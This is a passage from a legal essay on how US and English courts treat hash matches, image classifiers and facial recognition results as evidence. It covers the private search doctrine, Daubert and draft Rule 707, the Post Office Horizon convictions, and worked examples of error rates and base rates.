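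Even on Newsom's view, the prosecution has to show that the matching is accurate. In Brillhart's case, an investigator testified that two files with the same hash are the same file, and nobody contradicted her. In Lowers's case, the prosecution waived a hearing and offered no evidence of accuracy, while an affidavit from a Google employee mentioned matches to "very similar" images. When asked about accuracy on appeal, the prosecutor cited odds of one in 9.2 quintillion but could not name an expert who had given that figure. The full number, which Newsom quotes from an earlier case, is 9,223,372,036,854,775,808, or exactly 2 to the power of 63, so it looks like a count of possible hash values rather than a measurement of how often Google's software is wrong.

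A correct hash match can also be to an image that was wrongly labeled. *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a suit by Lawshe, whom the two companies had reported over images that were not CSAM. He faced criminal charges, which he later got dropped. The court rejected his claims about the first report, which relied on a hash match tagged "apparent CSAM", but let him pursue his claims about the second.

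Defendants who win the argument about the warrant often gain little. American courts exclude unlawfully obtained evidence mainly to deter police misconduct, so they may still admit it if the officers acted in good faith or if its connection to the unlawful search is weak. Wilson got his conviction vacated, but Maher's stood because the police had acted in good faith, and Lowers's stood because so much had happened between the unlawful viewing and the discovery of his drives.

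### When the flag is a guess about a new image

*Reddick* and *Miller* both depend on a person having seen the same picture before, but no one has when a classifier flags a new image. Unless an employee checks the image, the officer who opens the file is the first person to find out whether the classifier was right, so it is hard to argue that the officer learns nothing new.

The closest ruling so far concerns inexact hash matches. Stephen Johnson had uploaded more than two hundred illegal videos to Google Drive, and Google reported them after its video-matching tool flagged them, without human review. The tool recognises parts of known videos and slightly modified versions, so it was unclear whether any of Johnson's files was identical to one that a Google employee had watched. In July 2026, Pan wrote that her court knew of no decision applying the private search doctrine to an inexact match,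 and declined to issue the first. She assumed that the detective had needed a warrant but upheld the conviction. He had opened a few of the files before applying for a warrant, and a magistrate judge then told him that he did not need one.

Courts may already have approved inexact matches while describing them as exact. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which can match images despite small alterations, produced the flags in *Reddick*. It also flagged a 16-second video on Michael Gasper's Snapchat account. In January 2026, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a detective could view that video without a warrant because he was virtually certain to find nothing significant beyond what Snapchat's scan had revealed. Even an inexact match, however, can be traced to an image that a person has viewed.

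A classifier's score is also more like a label than a hash is. The program calculates both from the file's contents, but a hash identifies the file. A score only describes it, and thousands of different pictures can receive the same score. Chief Judge Brennan, who agreed with Newsom in a separate opinion in Braun's case, compared a hash match with a computer that recognises a published judgment and gives its citation. A classifier would be more like a program that guesses what an unread judgment is about. But Newsom's opinion does not settle the matter, because he expressly left open whether a private search needs any human involvement.

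Prosecutors have other arguments that do not depend on a match. The simplest is that an employee viewed the file before the police did, as Google's reviewers do with newly flagged images. In Andreas Rauch Sharak's case, summarised in Wisconsin Law Journal's *Fourth Amendment-Private Search Doctrine* (2026), Google's systems flagged some images, an employee viewed them, and an officer then viewed the same files. The Wisconsin State Public Defender notes that courts have allowed the police to repeat that kind of viewing. The argument should apply whether a hash list or a classifier flagged the file.

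Prosecutors can also argue that users give up their privacy by accepting a company's terms of service. In a case about Dropbox files, the trial judge found that accepting the terms amounted to consent. Three other appeals courts appear to disagree, according to the Seventh Circuit (2026). Judge Randolph, who sat with Pan in Johnson's case, would have held that Google's terms left Johnson with no reasonable expectation of privacy in the files. He added that illegal material is in an account only because the user decided to put it there. That reasoning assumes the flag is correct. If a classifier wrongly flags a lawful family photograph, the photograph's owner would lose privacy because of the program's mistake.

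Randolph also compared algorithms with dogs trained to sniff out drugs. The comparison suits a trained classifier better than a hash list, but it justifies less police searching than he suggests. Thacker rejected it in Lowers's case. Officers may search a car after a dog's alert because the car could drive away and because drivers expect less privacy on the road. They normally need a warrant to search a closed container even after an alert, and the police already had copies of Lowers's files.

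Until a court rules on a classifier's flag, it is safer for the police to get a warrant for the flagged file and open it before asking to search a home. Opening a file is a much smaller intrusion, and the magistrate judge in Johnson's case thought that hash matches established probable cause to open one. Flags from a classifier with a good record of confirmed flags might too.

### The face-recognition lead in the Tolbert case

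Defendants can also attack a lead that the prosecution never intends to show a jury, as in a Cleveland murder case. In February 2024, street cameras recorded a man in dark Adidas clothing shooting another man twice and later running towards 403 East 152nd Street. Six days after the shooting, detectives watching a live feed saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk leave the area of that address and go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, a police intelligence office that uses Clearview AI's facial recognition. The Center's report pointed to Qeyeon Tolbert, who the detectives wrote was on parole at Apartment 1 of 403 East 152nd Street.

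The report warned that its results were investigative leads and that nobody should use them as evidence or in any court filing. In *State v. Tolbert*, Judge Calabrese (2025) recounts that the detective's warrant application said only that the police had "received an identification" through the Fusion Center. It did not mention facial recognition or the warning. Officers searched the apartment and found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas jumpsuit.

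Tolbert asked for a hearing on whether the facial recognition result was reliable enough for trial. The trial court did not hold one, because the prosecution said it would not offer the result to the jury. It did hold a hearing under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), which lets defendants argue that an officer misled the judge who issued the warrant. A defendant has to show that the officer deliberately or recklessly made a false statement or left something out, and that an accurate application would not have established probable cause.

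In January 2025, the trial judge suppressed everything from the apartment and compared the Fusion Center to an anonymous informant whose information was "admittedly unreliable". The appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025 and sent the case back because the judge had not ruled on whether the application contained false or misleading statements. The trial court again ruled for Tolbert, and the prosecution appealed a second time. That appeal was still pending in April 2026, when the American Civil Liberties Union and three other groups filed a brief supporting him.

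*Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) states that the search returned photographs of several different people, so the detective had no single identification to report. It also reports at least 14 known wrongful arrests in which police relied on mistaken facial recognition results.

Whether the prosecution should lose its evidence because of the omission depends on what the application still shows without the face match. The cameras showed the gunman running towards the building, and detectives later saw a man who resembled him going in and out of it, which is a fairly strong case for searching somewhere inside. But in the passages that Calabrese quotes, only the paragraph about the identification connects the man to Apartment 1. Police explained in a report from the day after the application that the front entrance opens directly into that apartment, but a court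 assessing probable cause generally considers only what the application contained. Tolbert also argued that video showed the suspect entering and leaving a different building, number 363, on the night of the shooting.

A *Franks* hearing tests the officer's honesty more than the software's accuracy. If the detective had disclosed the warning and the other candidates, Tolbert would have had much weaker grounds for complaint, even if Clearview's program were quite inaccurate.

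### When the output has to prove something

A classifier's result is most likely to reach a jury when neither side has better evidence on the same point. For instance, the file may be gone, leaving only a log entry with a category and a score. In Lowers's case, Google's list held hashes but not the images they were made from, and no evidence indicated that Google kept copies. If Lowers's files had disappeared too, a jury would have had only the record of a match. If a classifier had instead flagged a new image, there would have been no earlier copy to look for.

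Investigators may also seize more files than people can review. The prosecution can seek to prove guilt by showing the jury a few of them, as it did with Brillhart. The total matters more at sentencing, because the US guidelines recommend longer sentences for larger collections, with a top tier of 600 or more images. A prosecutor who gave the court a classifier's count would be using the output as proof, and enough wrong flags could move a defendant into a higher tier.

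In other cases, everyone can see the picture but looking at it does not settle the dispute. A program might estimate that the person in it was 16 when the defence says she was 19. If investigators can identify her, her birth certificate shows how old she was, so the estimate matters mainly when they cannot. Similarly, a face or voice comparison becomes important at trial when no clothing, weapon, phone record or confession connects the suspect to the recording.

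Whether an image is synthetic can now decide a case. In August 2026, a federal appeals court in Chicago held in *United States v. Anderegg* that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated CSAM at home if it does not depict a particular child, as PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) reports. The court considered itself bound by older Supreme Court precedent on obscene material in the home, and one judge asked the Supreme Court for new guidance, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026).

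The defendant in that case had made thousands of images with a modified version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. If the two sides dispute the origin of a picture found at home, each may offer a result from a different detector, and the judge would have to decide whether either detector was reliable enough for the jury to hear its result.

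## Who has to prove that the classifier is reliable

In US federal courts, the party that offers an expert's opinion has to prove that the opinion is reliable. It is unclear whether the same duty applies when a classifier's result reaches the jury without an expert, and the committee that drafts the evidence rules has worked for three years on a new rule to settle this. English courts, by contrast, presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone gave them a reason to doubt it.

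### General acceptance

The older American test for admitting scientific evidence comes from a murder trial in Washington, D.C. James Frye wanted an expert to tell the jury that he had passed an early lie detector test, which measured blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and the appeals court upheld that decision in *Frye v. United States* (1923) because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. A judge who applies this test decides whether the relevant specialists think a technique works, rather than whether it does.

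Federal courts stopped using the Frye test in 1993, but several large states, including California, New York and Washington, still use a version of it. The test requires that the relevant specialists generally accept a method, and it is hard to say who those specialists are for a classifier. Almost any computer scientist accepts that a neural network can learn to sort images, but far fewer people know whether one company's detector works on pictures from a seized phone, and most of them may work for the company.

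The test also suits techniques that stay the same. Once an appeals court has accepted a technique, later judges can usually admit it without another hearing. But retraining a detector changes its weights, and perhaps the mistakes it makes, so a court's approval of one version may be little reason to admit the next.

Under California's version, from *People v. Kelly* (1976), the proponent must show that the relevant scientists accept the technique, that the witness who says so is a qualified expert, and that the operator followed correct procedures in the case at hand. In *People v. Hardy* (2021), the California Court of Appeal considered evidence from ShotSpotter, a network of outdoor microphones that police use to detect gunfire. The system calculates where a sound came from by comparing when it reached each microphone. Software helps separate gunshots from fireworks and similar noises,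 and human reviewers listen to the recordings. The court held that the trial judge should have held a *Kelly* hearing before admitting the evidence.

*Hardy* is fairly close to the problem of a CSAM detector because part of ShotSpotter is a classifier. The fact that many police departments already used ShotSpotter did not excuse the prosecution from a hearing. But the court did not find the system unreliable, and another judge could hold the hearing and admit the same kind of evidence. Such a hearing would also have to assess separately how well ShotSpotter recognises gunfire and how well it locates it, since it might do one well and the other badly, and only one may matter in a given case.

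In *State of Washington v. Puloka* (2024), the defendant was the proponent of the evidence. Joshua Puloka, charged with murder over a 2021 shooting outside a bar near Seattle, said he had acted in self-defence. A bystander had filmed part of the incident on a phone, and the defence hired a video editor, who sharpened the footage with a commercial AI program. A forensic video analyst testified for the prosecution that the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so the program had supplied most of what the jury would see.

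Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video. Film editors often use such enhancement programs, but he treated forensic video analysts as the relevant specialists and found that they did not accept the technique. He also expected the video to confuse the jury and cause a long side dispute about how the program worked.

*Puloka* is weak authority on classifiers because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and because an enhancement program creates a new picture, whereas a classifier only scores an existing one. McCullough's choice of specialists is more useful. If another judge followed him, the question of whether a CSAM detector is reliable would go to forensic examiners rather than the engineers who build neural networks, and few examiners may have tested the detector.

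### The *Daubert* factors

The Supreme Court abandoned the Frye test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. Lower courts had excluded the families' experts, partly because they had reanalysed earlier studies without publishing the results. The Supreme Court held that judges must assess for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid, and it suggested factors for them to consider:

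- whether anyone can test the technique, and whether anyone has
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether there are standards for how people use it
- whether the relevant specialists generally accept it

No single factor is essential, and judges may consider others. Kozinski, who later decided the Google Earth case, excluded the families' experts again under the new test when the lawsuit returned to his court. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to technical experts such as engineers, so a proponent cannot avoid this review by arguing that a classifier is engineering and not science.

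The Polish detector would do fairly well on several of these factors, because its developers tested it and published the results, including its mistakes. It would do less well on standards, because an investigator could choose almost any threshold. A company that publishes only a product page would have trouble with most of the factors, however good its detector.

### What Rule 702 requires

The rule makers later wrote the judge's duty into Rule 702, and they amended the text again in December 2023. The proponent now has to show the judge that it is more likely than not that:

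1. the expert's specialised knowledge will help the fact-finder
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
3. the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods
4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case

Suppose a picture no longer exists, and an examiner testifies that it was probably explicit because a detector gave it a score of 0.83. Her testimony could help the jury, who cannot look at the picture. The judge would want to know what the developers trained and tested the detector on, and whether the method works. Even if the method works, the examiner may have applied it badly. A detector that performs well on sharp photographs may do poorly on a frame from a dark, shaky video, and the developers would not have discovered this if they tested only photographs.

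Lawyers call "more likely than not" the preponderance standard. The Supreme Court adopted it for most admissibility rulings in 1987. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules put it into the text of Rule 702 in 2023 because, according to the committee, many courts and litigants had been treating the rule's requirements as matters of weight rather than admissibility. A judge makes this mistake by admitting a poorly tested detector on the grounds that the defence can cross-examine the expert about the testing. The committee now proposes to write the same standard into Rule 104(a), the general rule on admissibility.

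The difference from authentication can decide a case. A judge might think a detector is 40 percent likely to be reliable, but that a reasonable jury could find it reliable. The jury would hear the detector's score if reliability were part of authentication, but not under Rule 702. The preponderance standard applies only to the expert's method. A judge who is barely persuaded that a detector works may admit its result, but the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

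### The witness who only pressed the button

Rule 702 begins with "a witness who is qualified as an expert", so it clearly applies when an expert relies on a classifier to form an opinion. It is much less clear whether the rule applies when the proponent calls a police officer who loaded the files, started the program and printed the results, but knows nothing about how the program works. The proponent might also call no witness and instead offer a written certificate under Rule 902(13).

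A defence lawyer could object under Rule 701, which bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions based on scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge. The prosecutor could answer that the officer is only reporting what appeared on the screen, not giving an opinion. Some judges would probably still treat the officer's testimony as expert opinion, but the rule does not require them to.

The present rules may therefore reward a proponent for not calling an expert, since an expert would have to defend the detector's testing and data and the officer does not. At the committee's May 2026 meeting, Roth said that a judge could currently admit a program's analysis through a lay witness without any scrutiny under Rule 702, which she considered untenable.

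Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, used Cellebrite, a company whose tools copy data from phones, to illustrate the problem. A tool that makes an exact copy of a phone may not need an expert. But if investigators then feed the data into an AI program that looks for patterns or identifies the owner's key contacts, the program is doing an analyst's job. Likewise, in a CSAM investigation, copying 10,000 pictures from a phone is extraction, and sorting them into legal and illegal ones is analysis, even if one product does both.

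### How draft Rule 707 developed

The committee began to study AI in 2023. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* quotes Judge Richard Sullivan, then a committee member, as saying that the technology was reaching a point where no witness could explain how a machine had learned. He said this did not make the machine unreliable, but judges could not apply a traditional *Daubert* analysis to it. He became more confident that a new rule was necessary.

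The committee drafted a new Rule 707 rather than change Rule 702, which had just been amended and covers every kind of expert. According to National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), the draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

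Public comment on the proposed rule ran from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026, according to congress.wiki's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025). The committee also held two hearings in January. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the five witnesses at the first hearing were largely sceptical. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) mentions more than 70 written comments in the agenda for its May meeting. The minutes of that meeting record 59 comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

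Most commenters thought "machine-generated" covered too much, since a fax or an email is also machine-generated. Others found the exemption for simple scientific instruments vague. Many comments were about whether to require an expert. Some people wanted one every time, while others thought good test results might be enough.

Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, prepared three new versions. One required an expert to persuade the judge that the evidence was reliable. The strictest also required an expert at trial, whom the other side could cross-examine. Under that version, Rule 707 would have added almost nothing to Rule 702. The members preferred the third version, which ordinarily requires an expert but allows exceptions.

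On May 7, 2026, they agreed that the changes were large enough to need another round of public comment, but did not ask for one. They decided to take the redraft and a draft rule on deepfakes to technical experts and practising lawyers at their autumn meeting.

### What the redraft would require

The redraft replaces "machine-generated evidence" with a product of "artificial intelligence". The proponent must establish the four requirements of Rule 702, adapted to a result instead of a witness. Ordinarily the proponent must provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances the judge may rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The proponent must also give the other side reasonable notice. The rule does not apply to facts that a court can judicially notice, and Capra gave a distance from Google Maps as an example.

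Roth understood "provide an expert" to allow a written statement to the judge, so the jury might hear the result without an expert testifying. The committee acknowledges in its note to the redraft that this would make the result harder to challenge. It suggests that judges consider warning the jury that machine output can be wrong. The opponent could also call an expert, or show that the system had given inconsistent results, such as different scores for two copies of one picture.

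The redraft takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have defined. A neural network that scores pictures clearly fits this definition. Hash matching is harder to classify because it only compares numbers by a fixed procedure, but its output could be considered a decision about whether two files match. Since many CSAM reports start with a hash match, the committee should clarify in the note whether the definition covers hash matching.

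The committee also lists in its note what a judge would usually consider:

- **Training data.** It should be representative enough to give accurate results for the population involved in the case.
- **Validation.** Someone should have tested the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case.
- **Records.** The judge should find out what the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.
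- **Independent evaluation.** It matters whether people other than the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent can get access to it, for example through a research licence.
- **Information for the opponent.** The other side should learn how and why the system works, in about as much detail as it would get about a human expert's conclusion.

Because its training images are contraband, a CSAM detector could run into trouble with several of these at once.

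The committee warns in the note about systems whose results nobody can explain. It attributes the problem to a machine that has "developed the ability to program itself", which is a loose description of training. The committee thinks that in most such cases the judge should find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. However, the proponent may still be able to show reliability by calling an expert who describes the training and presents validation studies with a low rate of error. Proponents would need this kind of testimony for most neural networks.

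The redraft's title limits it to evidence presented at trial. The redraft would therefore not have affected the warrant in Tolbert's case, and it would not cover a flag that only led the police to other evidence.

### Who wanted the rule and who did not

The Justice Department would rather have no Rule 707. Its representative on the committee, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that parties were not yet offering AI evidence in court without experts. If they did, judges could already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. The department also believed that Rule 702 covered AI evidence, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Shapiro also worried that a prosecutor might suddenly need an expert for a tool that combines AI with ordinary software, even if courts had accepted it for years.

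Federal defenders disagreed, and Owens said they were already seeing such evidence in their cases. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also told the committee that the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases.

There is little public evidence to settle this. The Texas Law Review essay on authentication found only one opinion involving AI among nineteen, which fits the department's account. But a defence lawyer has less reason to raise an objection that would prompt an opinion if no rule clearly supports her. Only 15 of the 931 judges who responded to the Federal Judicial Center's survey had encountered a deepfake challenge, but the survey was about alleged fakes, not classifier results that a party openly offers as such.

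The department is right that Rule 611 already allows a judge to demand an expert. But the rule does not require judges to do so and sets no test for the expert to meet, so a defendant's protection would depend on which judge got the case. Prosecutors also offer this evidence most often in criminal cases, which gives the department a reason to prefer the present rules, just as defenders have a reason to want stricter ones.

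Other opponents feared that the rule would be too weak. The Washington Legal Foundation, which advocates free enterprise, agreed that juries should not hear unreliable AI evidence but argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the published text would let in more of it. A rule about evidence "without an expert witness" does suggest that parties can do without one. The redraft partly meets this objection by making an expert the normal requirement, and the committee states in the note that it does not want to encourage parties to replace live experts with AI.

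Testimony in the packet that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) assembled for its first hearing criticized the link to Rule 702 because that rule uses the vocabulary of human experts, which readers would have to translate for models and algorithms. The testimony urged the committee to write separate standards for machines, even if this took longer. Capra replied that experts often testify about AI results, so under separate standards a judge would have to apply one to the expert and another to the result she relied on. The redraft keeps the words of Rule 702 and leaves the translation to the note, which uses terms such as training data and validation but, unlike the text of the rule, does not bind judges.

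### The October 2026 symposium

Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ) represents corporations and defence lawyers in civil cases. In its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, LCJ wanted the symposium to consider first whether the drafts were necessary, and then whether companies could comply with them as technology changed.

The committee met in Boston on October 15. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the opening panel, on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she does not believe there will be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. The panel also included the image forensics researcher Hany Farid and a representative of the US standards agency NIST.

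Anderson's prediction matters for classifiers that label images as synthetic. Her company and Norder's company both work on watermarks and records of a file's origin, the main alternatives to detection, so the two may be more pessimistic about detection than an academic would be. But the prediction is also an admission against their interest, since their companies make the images. A lawyer seeking to exclude a "likely AI-generated" result could quote it to the judge, and the proponent would need good, recent test results in reply.

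Under the committee's working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. In May, Shapiro asked how anyone could present the initial evidence of fabrication if the fakes are undetectable. Capra suggested looking at other signs, such as the device on which the file was found. Brinsa reports that Capra has since proposed a list of such signs for the rule's note, including inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the record of who held the file.

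A party might also offer a detector's result as the first showing. The judge is not bound by most evidence rules when deciding admissibility, so even a result the jury could not see might shift the burden of proof. The draft would not apply to images that the prosecution presents as AI-generated in a child exploitation case, because nobody claims they are real.

The committee still has no rule in force. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the AI project as held up by concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI, with officials "inching toward mothballing" it. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee, calculated in May that a deepfake rule published for comment that summer could not take effect before December 2028. Publication a year later would presumably move the date to December 2029, by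 which time most of the detectors in use today will have been retrained or replaced. That date agrees with the estimate in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that Rule 707 was more than three years away at the earliest.

In the meantime, an opposing lawyer can still argue that evidence from someone who only ran the classifier is in effect expert testimony, and offer the list in the committee's note as a sensible way to test it. The judge may reject the argument because the committee never approved the redraft, but the reasoning does not depend on the redraft being in force.

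### The English presumption and the Post Office

English law once required a party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record's accuracy. This rule was in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, and a certificate from someone responsible for the computer was often enough to satisfy it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997 because it considered the section burdensome and thought most computer errors were either easy to notice or caused by people entering wrong data. Parliament repealed the section with effect from 2000.

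The courts then fell back on an older presumption that mechanical devices, such as traffic lights, had been in working order unless there was evidence to the contrary. An accused person who doubted a computer had to point to some evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that the computer worked. This burden is manageable with a traffic light, which other drivers have seen, but much harder to meet with software when the prosecution or its supplier holds the error logs.

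The Post Office prosecutions showed how much harm this could do. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, recorded shortfalls in the accounts of post office branches. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran or worked in those branches were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting. The Post Office itself prosecuted most of them. Seema Misra challenged Horizon at her trial and asked for more records about it, but in 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

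Hundreds of branch managers sued the Post Office, and in 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

The presumption was only one cause of the wrongful convictions. Many of the accused pleaded guilty, often to a lesser charge, so no court tested the software in their cases. The Court of Appeal mainly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew about the problems. But these failures and the presumption reinforced each other, because the accused needed evidence of a fault to displace the presumption and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

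From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on software in criminal cases. It asked whether the presumption was still suitable and how any new rule could distinguish evidence that software generates from everyday digital material such as text messages and photographs. A classifier's score would count as software-generated evidence. A rule that required proof for every text message would bring back the inconvenience that led to the repeal of section 69.

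The presumption that a computer was working properly has a further weakness for classifiers, because a court could correctly presume that a classifier was in working order and still not know how often it was wrong. Horizon's faults were departures from what its designers intended, so it made sense to ask whether the system was working properly. But the early Polish detector was working as designed when it wrongly flagged food and beds.

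English judges can also control such evidence through the rule that expert opinion must have a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. The court's practice directions list factors to consider, such as the quality of the data and the validity of the expert's methods. These resemble the *Daubert* factors, but they don't apply if the prosecution persuades a judge that a score is just a computer record rather than expert opinion. England then has the same gap as the United States, and the presumption makes it wider.

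### Ontario's draft civil rules

Canadian courts are closer to the American position on experts. In *R. v. J.-L.J.* (2000), the Supreme Court of Canada used the *Daubert* factors to assess novel science, and the party offering the expert must show that the evidence is reliable enough to admit. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and that the text is expected in November 2026.

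The Ontario rules apply to civil lawsuits, so they could matter if a user sued a company that had reported him to the police because of a classifier's flag, as Lawshe did in the United States over two reports. They would not govern the user's criminal trial, because in Canada the federal Parliament, not the provinces, makes criminal procedure law.

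## Error rates and what a score proves

American and English judges are supposed to consider how reliable a method is before they let a jury hear expert evidence based on it. However, a classifier has more than one error rate, and a seller can choose which to quote. A detector might sort 99.9 percent of files correctly and still be wrong about most of the files it flags.

### The measures, with a worked example

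To measure a detector's errors, a tester runs it on files whose true category is already known. An illegal file that the detector flags is a true positive (TP), and one that it misses is a false negative (FN). An innocent file that it flags is a false positive (FP), and one that it passes is a true negative (TN). The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of illegal files that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent files that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged files that are illegal. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the detector flags an illegal file than an innocent one.

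Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of illegal files and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent ones. A company runs it on 1,000,000 uploads, 100 of them illegal. The police run the same detector on a seized drive with 10,000 files, 2,000 of them illegal.

| Measure | Formula | Uploads | Seized drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% | 1,800 ÷ 2,000 = 90% |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 1,000 ÷ 999,900 ≈ 0.1% | 8 ÷ 8,000 = 0.1% |
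| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 90 ÷ 1,090 ≈ 8% | 1,800 ÷ 1,808 ≈ 99.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | detection rate ÷ false positive rate | 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900 | 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900 |

About 8 percent of the company's flags are right, compared with over 99 percent of the flags on the drive. The detector is equally good in both settings, and only the base rate differs. The company has so many innocent uploads that an error rate of 0.1 percent produces about 1,000 wrong flags, compared with 90 right ones. Overall accuracy is misleading here because the detector sorts 99.9 percent of the uploads correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would sort 99.99 percent correctly.

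The likelihood ratio measures how much a flag should change somebody's estimate:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The odds that a randomly chosen upload is illegal are about 1 to 10,000. A flag raises them to 900 to 10,000, a probability of about 8 percent. On the drive, the odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 900 to 4, a probability of 99.6 percent. TrueAllele's figure of 5.88 billion for the cord in Wakefield's case was also a likelihood ratio. It meant that the DNA signals were 5.88 billion times more probable if Wakefield had contributed to them than if an unrelated person had.

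An expert with good test results can tell a jury that the ratio is 900, but she cannot supply the starting odds. The example assumes that the drive holds 2,000 illegal files, which the prosecution would have to prove in a real case. If the owner is innocent, every flag is wrong. A detector with this error rate would flag about 10 of 10,000 innocent files, so a dozen flags on such a drive are weak evidence. It would be very hard to explain 1,808 flags as errors unless the detector makes far more mistakes on this person's pictures than it did in testing.

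Lawyers on both sides can misuse these figures. A prosecutor might argue that because the detector flags only 0.1 percent of innocent files, there is only a 0.1 percent chance that this file is innocent. This is the prosecutor's fallacy. The chance that a flagged upload is innocent is actually about 92 percent. A defence lawyer would make the opposite mistake by quoting the 8 percent figure when other evidence, such as an explicit file name, raises the starting odds.

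### Why 0.98 is not a 98 percent chance of guilt

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 980 of every 1,000 files with a score near 0.98 are illegal. As a formula, P(illegal | score = *s*) = *s*. Ordinary training does not guarantee this. A file's scores add up to 1, so they look like probabilities even when the classifier is poorly calibrated.

Even a well-calibrated score depends on the mix of files in the test. Suppose another detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half of the files are illegal. A score of 0.98 then means odds of 49 to 1 that a file is illegal. Since the odds started at 1 to 1, the score has a likelihood ratio of 49. Among the million uploads, the same score would mean odds of about 49 to 10,000, or a 0.5 percent chance that the file is illegal. On the seized drive, it would mean a chance of about 92 percent.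 The developer can recalibrate the scores for a new setting if the base rate there is known.

The score also concerns only the picture. It does not help establish whether the defendant put the file on the phone, knew it was there or ever opened it. Even if there really were a 98 percent chance that the picture is illegal, the prosecution would still have to prove the rest of the offence with other evidence.

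### What zero errors in 3,000 trials can show

A company may report that its detector made no mistakes on 3,000 innocent images, but the detector's false positive rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is about 5 percent for a rate of 0.1 percent and about 22 percent for a rate of 0.05 percent, so a detector with either rate could have produced the company's result.

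When a test produces no errors, statisticians usually rule out any error rate that would give that result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest remaining rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, a shortcut known as the rule of three. With 3,000 trials, that limit is 0.1 percent, which could still mean 1,000 wrong flags among a million uploads. To support a claim of one error in a million, the company would need to test about three million innocent images without a mistake. If the detector also finds 90 percent of illegal files, an expert could fairly divide 90 percent by the 0.1 percent limit and say that the likelihood ratio is at least about 900. Dividing by the observed error rate of zero instead would make the ratio infinite.

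The calculation assumes the trials are independent. A set of 3,000 frames from 30 videos is closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000, because a detector that misclassifies a bedroom in one frame will probably misclassify it in the others.

Forensic science has had this problem with human examiners too. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) recommended that experts give juries the upper limit on the error rate as well as the measured rate. In a large FBI study, fingerprint examiners had made about one false match in 604 comparisons, and PCAST calculated that the true rate could be as high as one in 306.

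### When a published rate no longer applies

A false positive rate is an average over a particular collection of innocent files. Suppose the detector in the worked example wrongly flags 0.05 percent of ordinary pictures but 5 percent of pictures of children at the beach or in the bath. If 1 in 100 innocent uploads is a beach or bath picture, the advertised average of 0.1 percent is accurate for uploads overall. But on a parent's phone where 3 in 10 innocent pictures are of this kind, the same detector has a false positive rate of about 1.5 percent, or about 150 of every 10,000 innocent photographs. The likelihood ratio for that phone falls from 900 to about 60.

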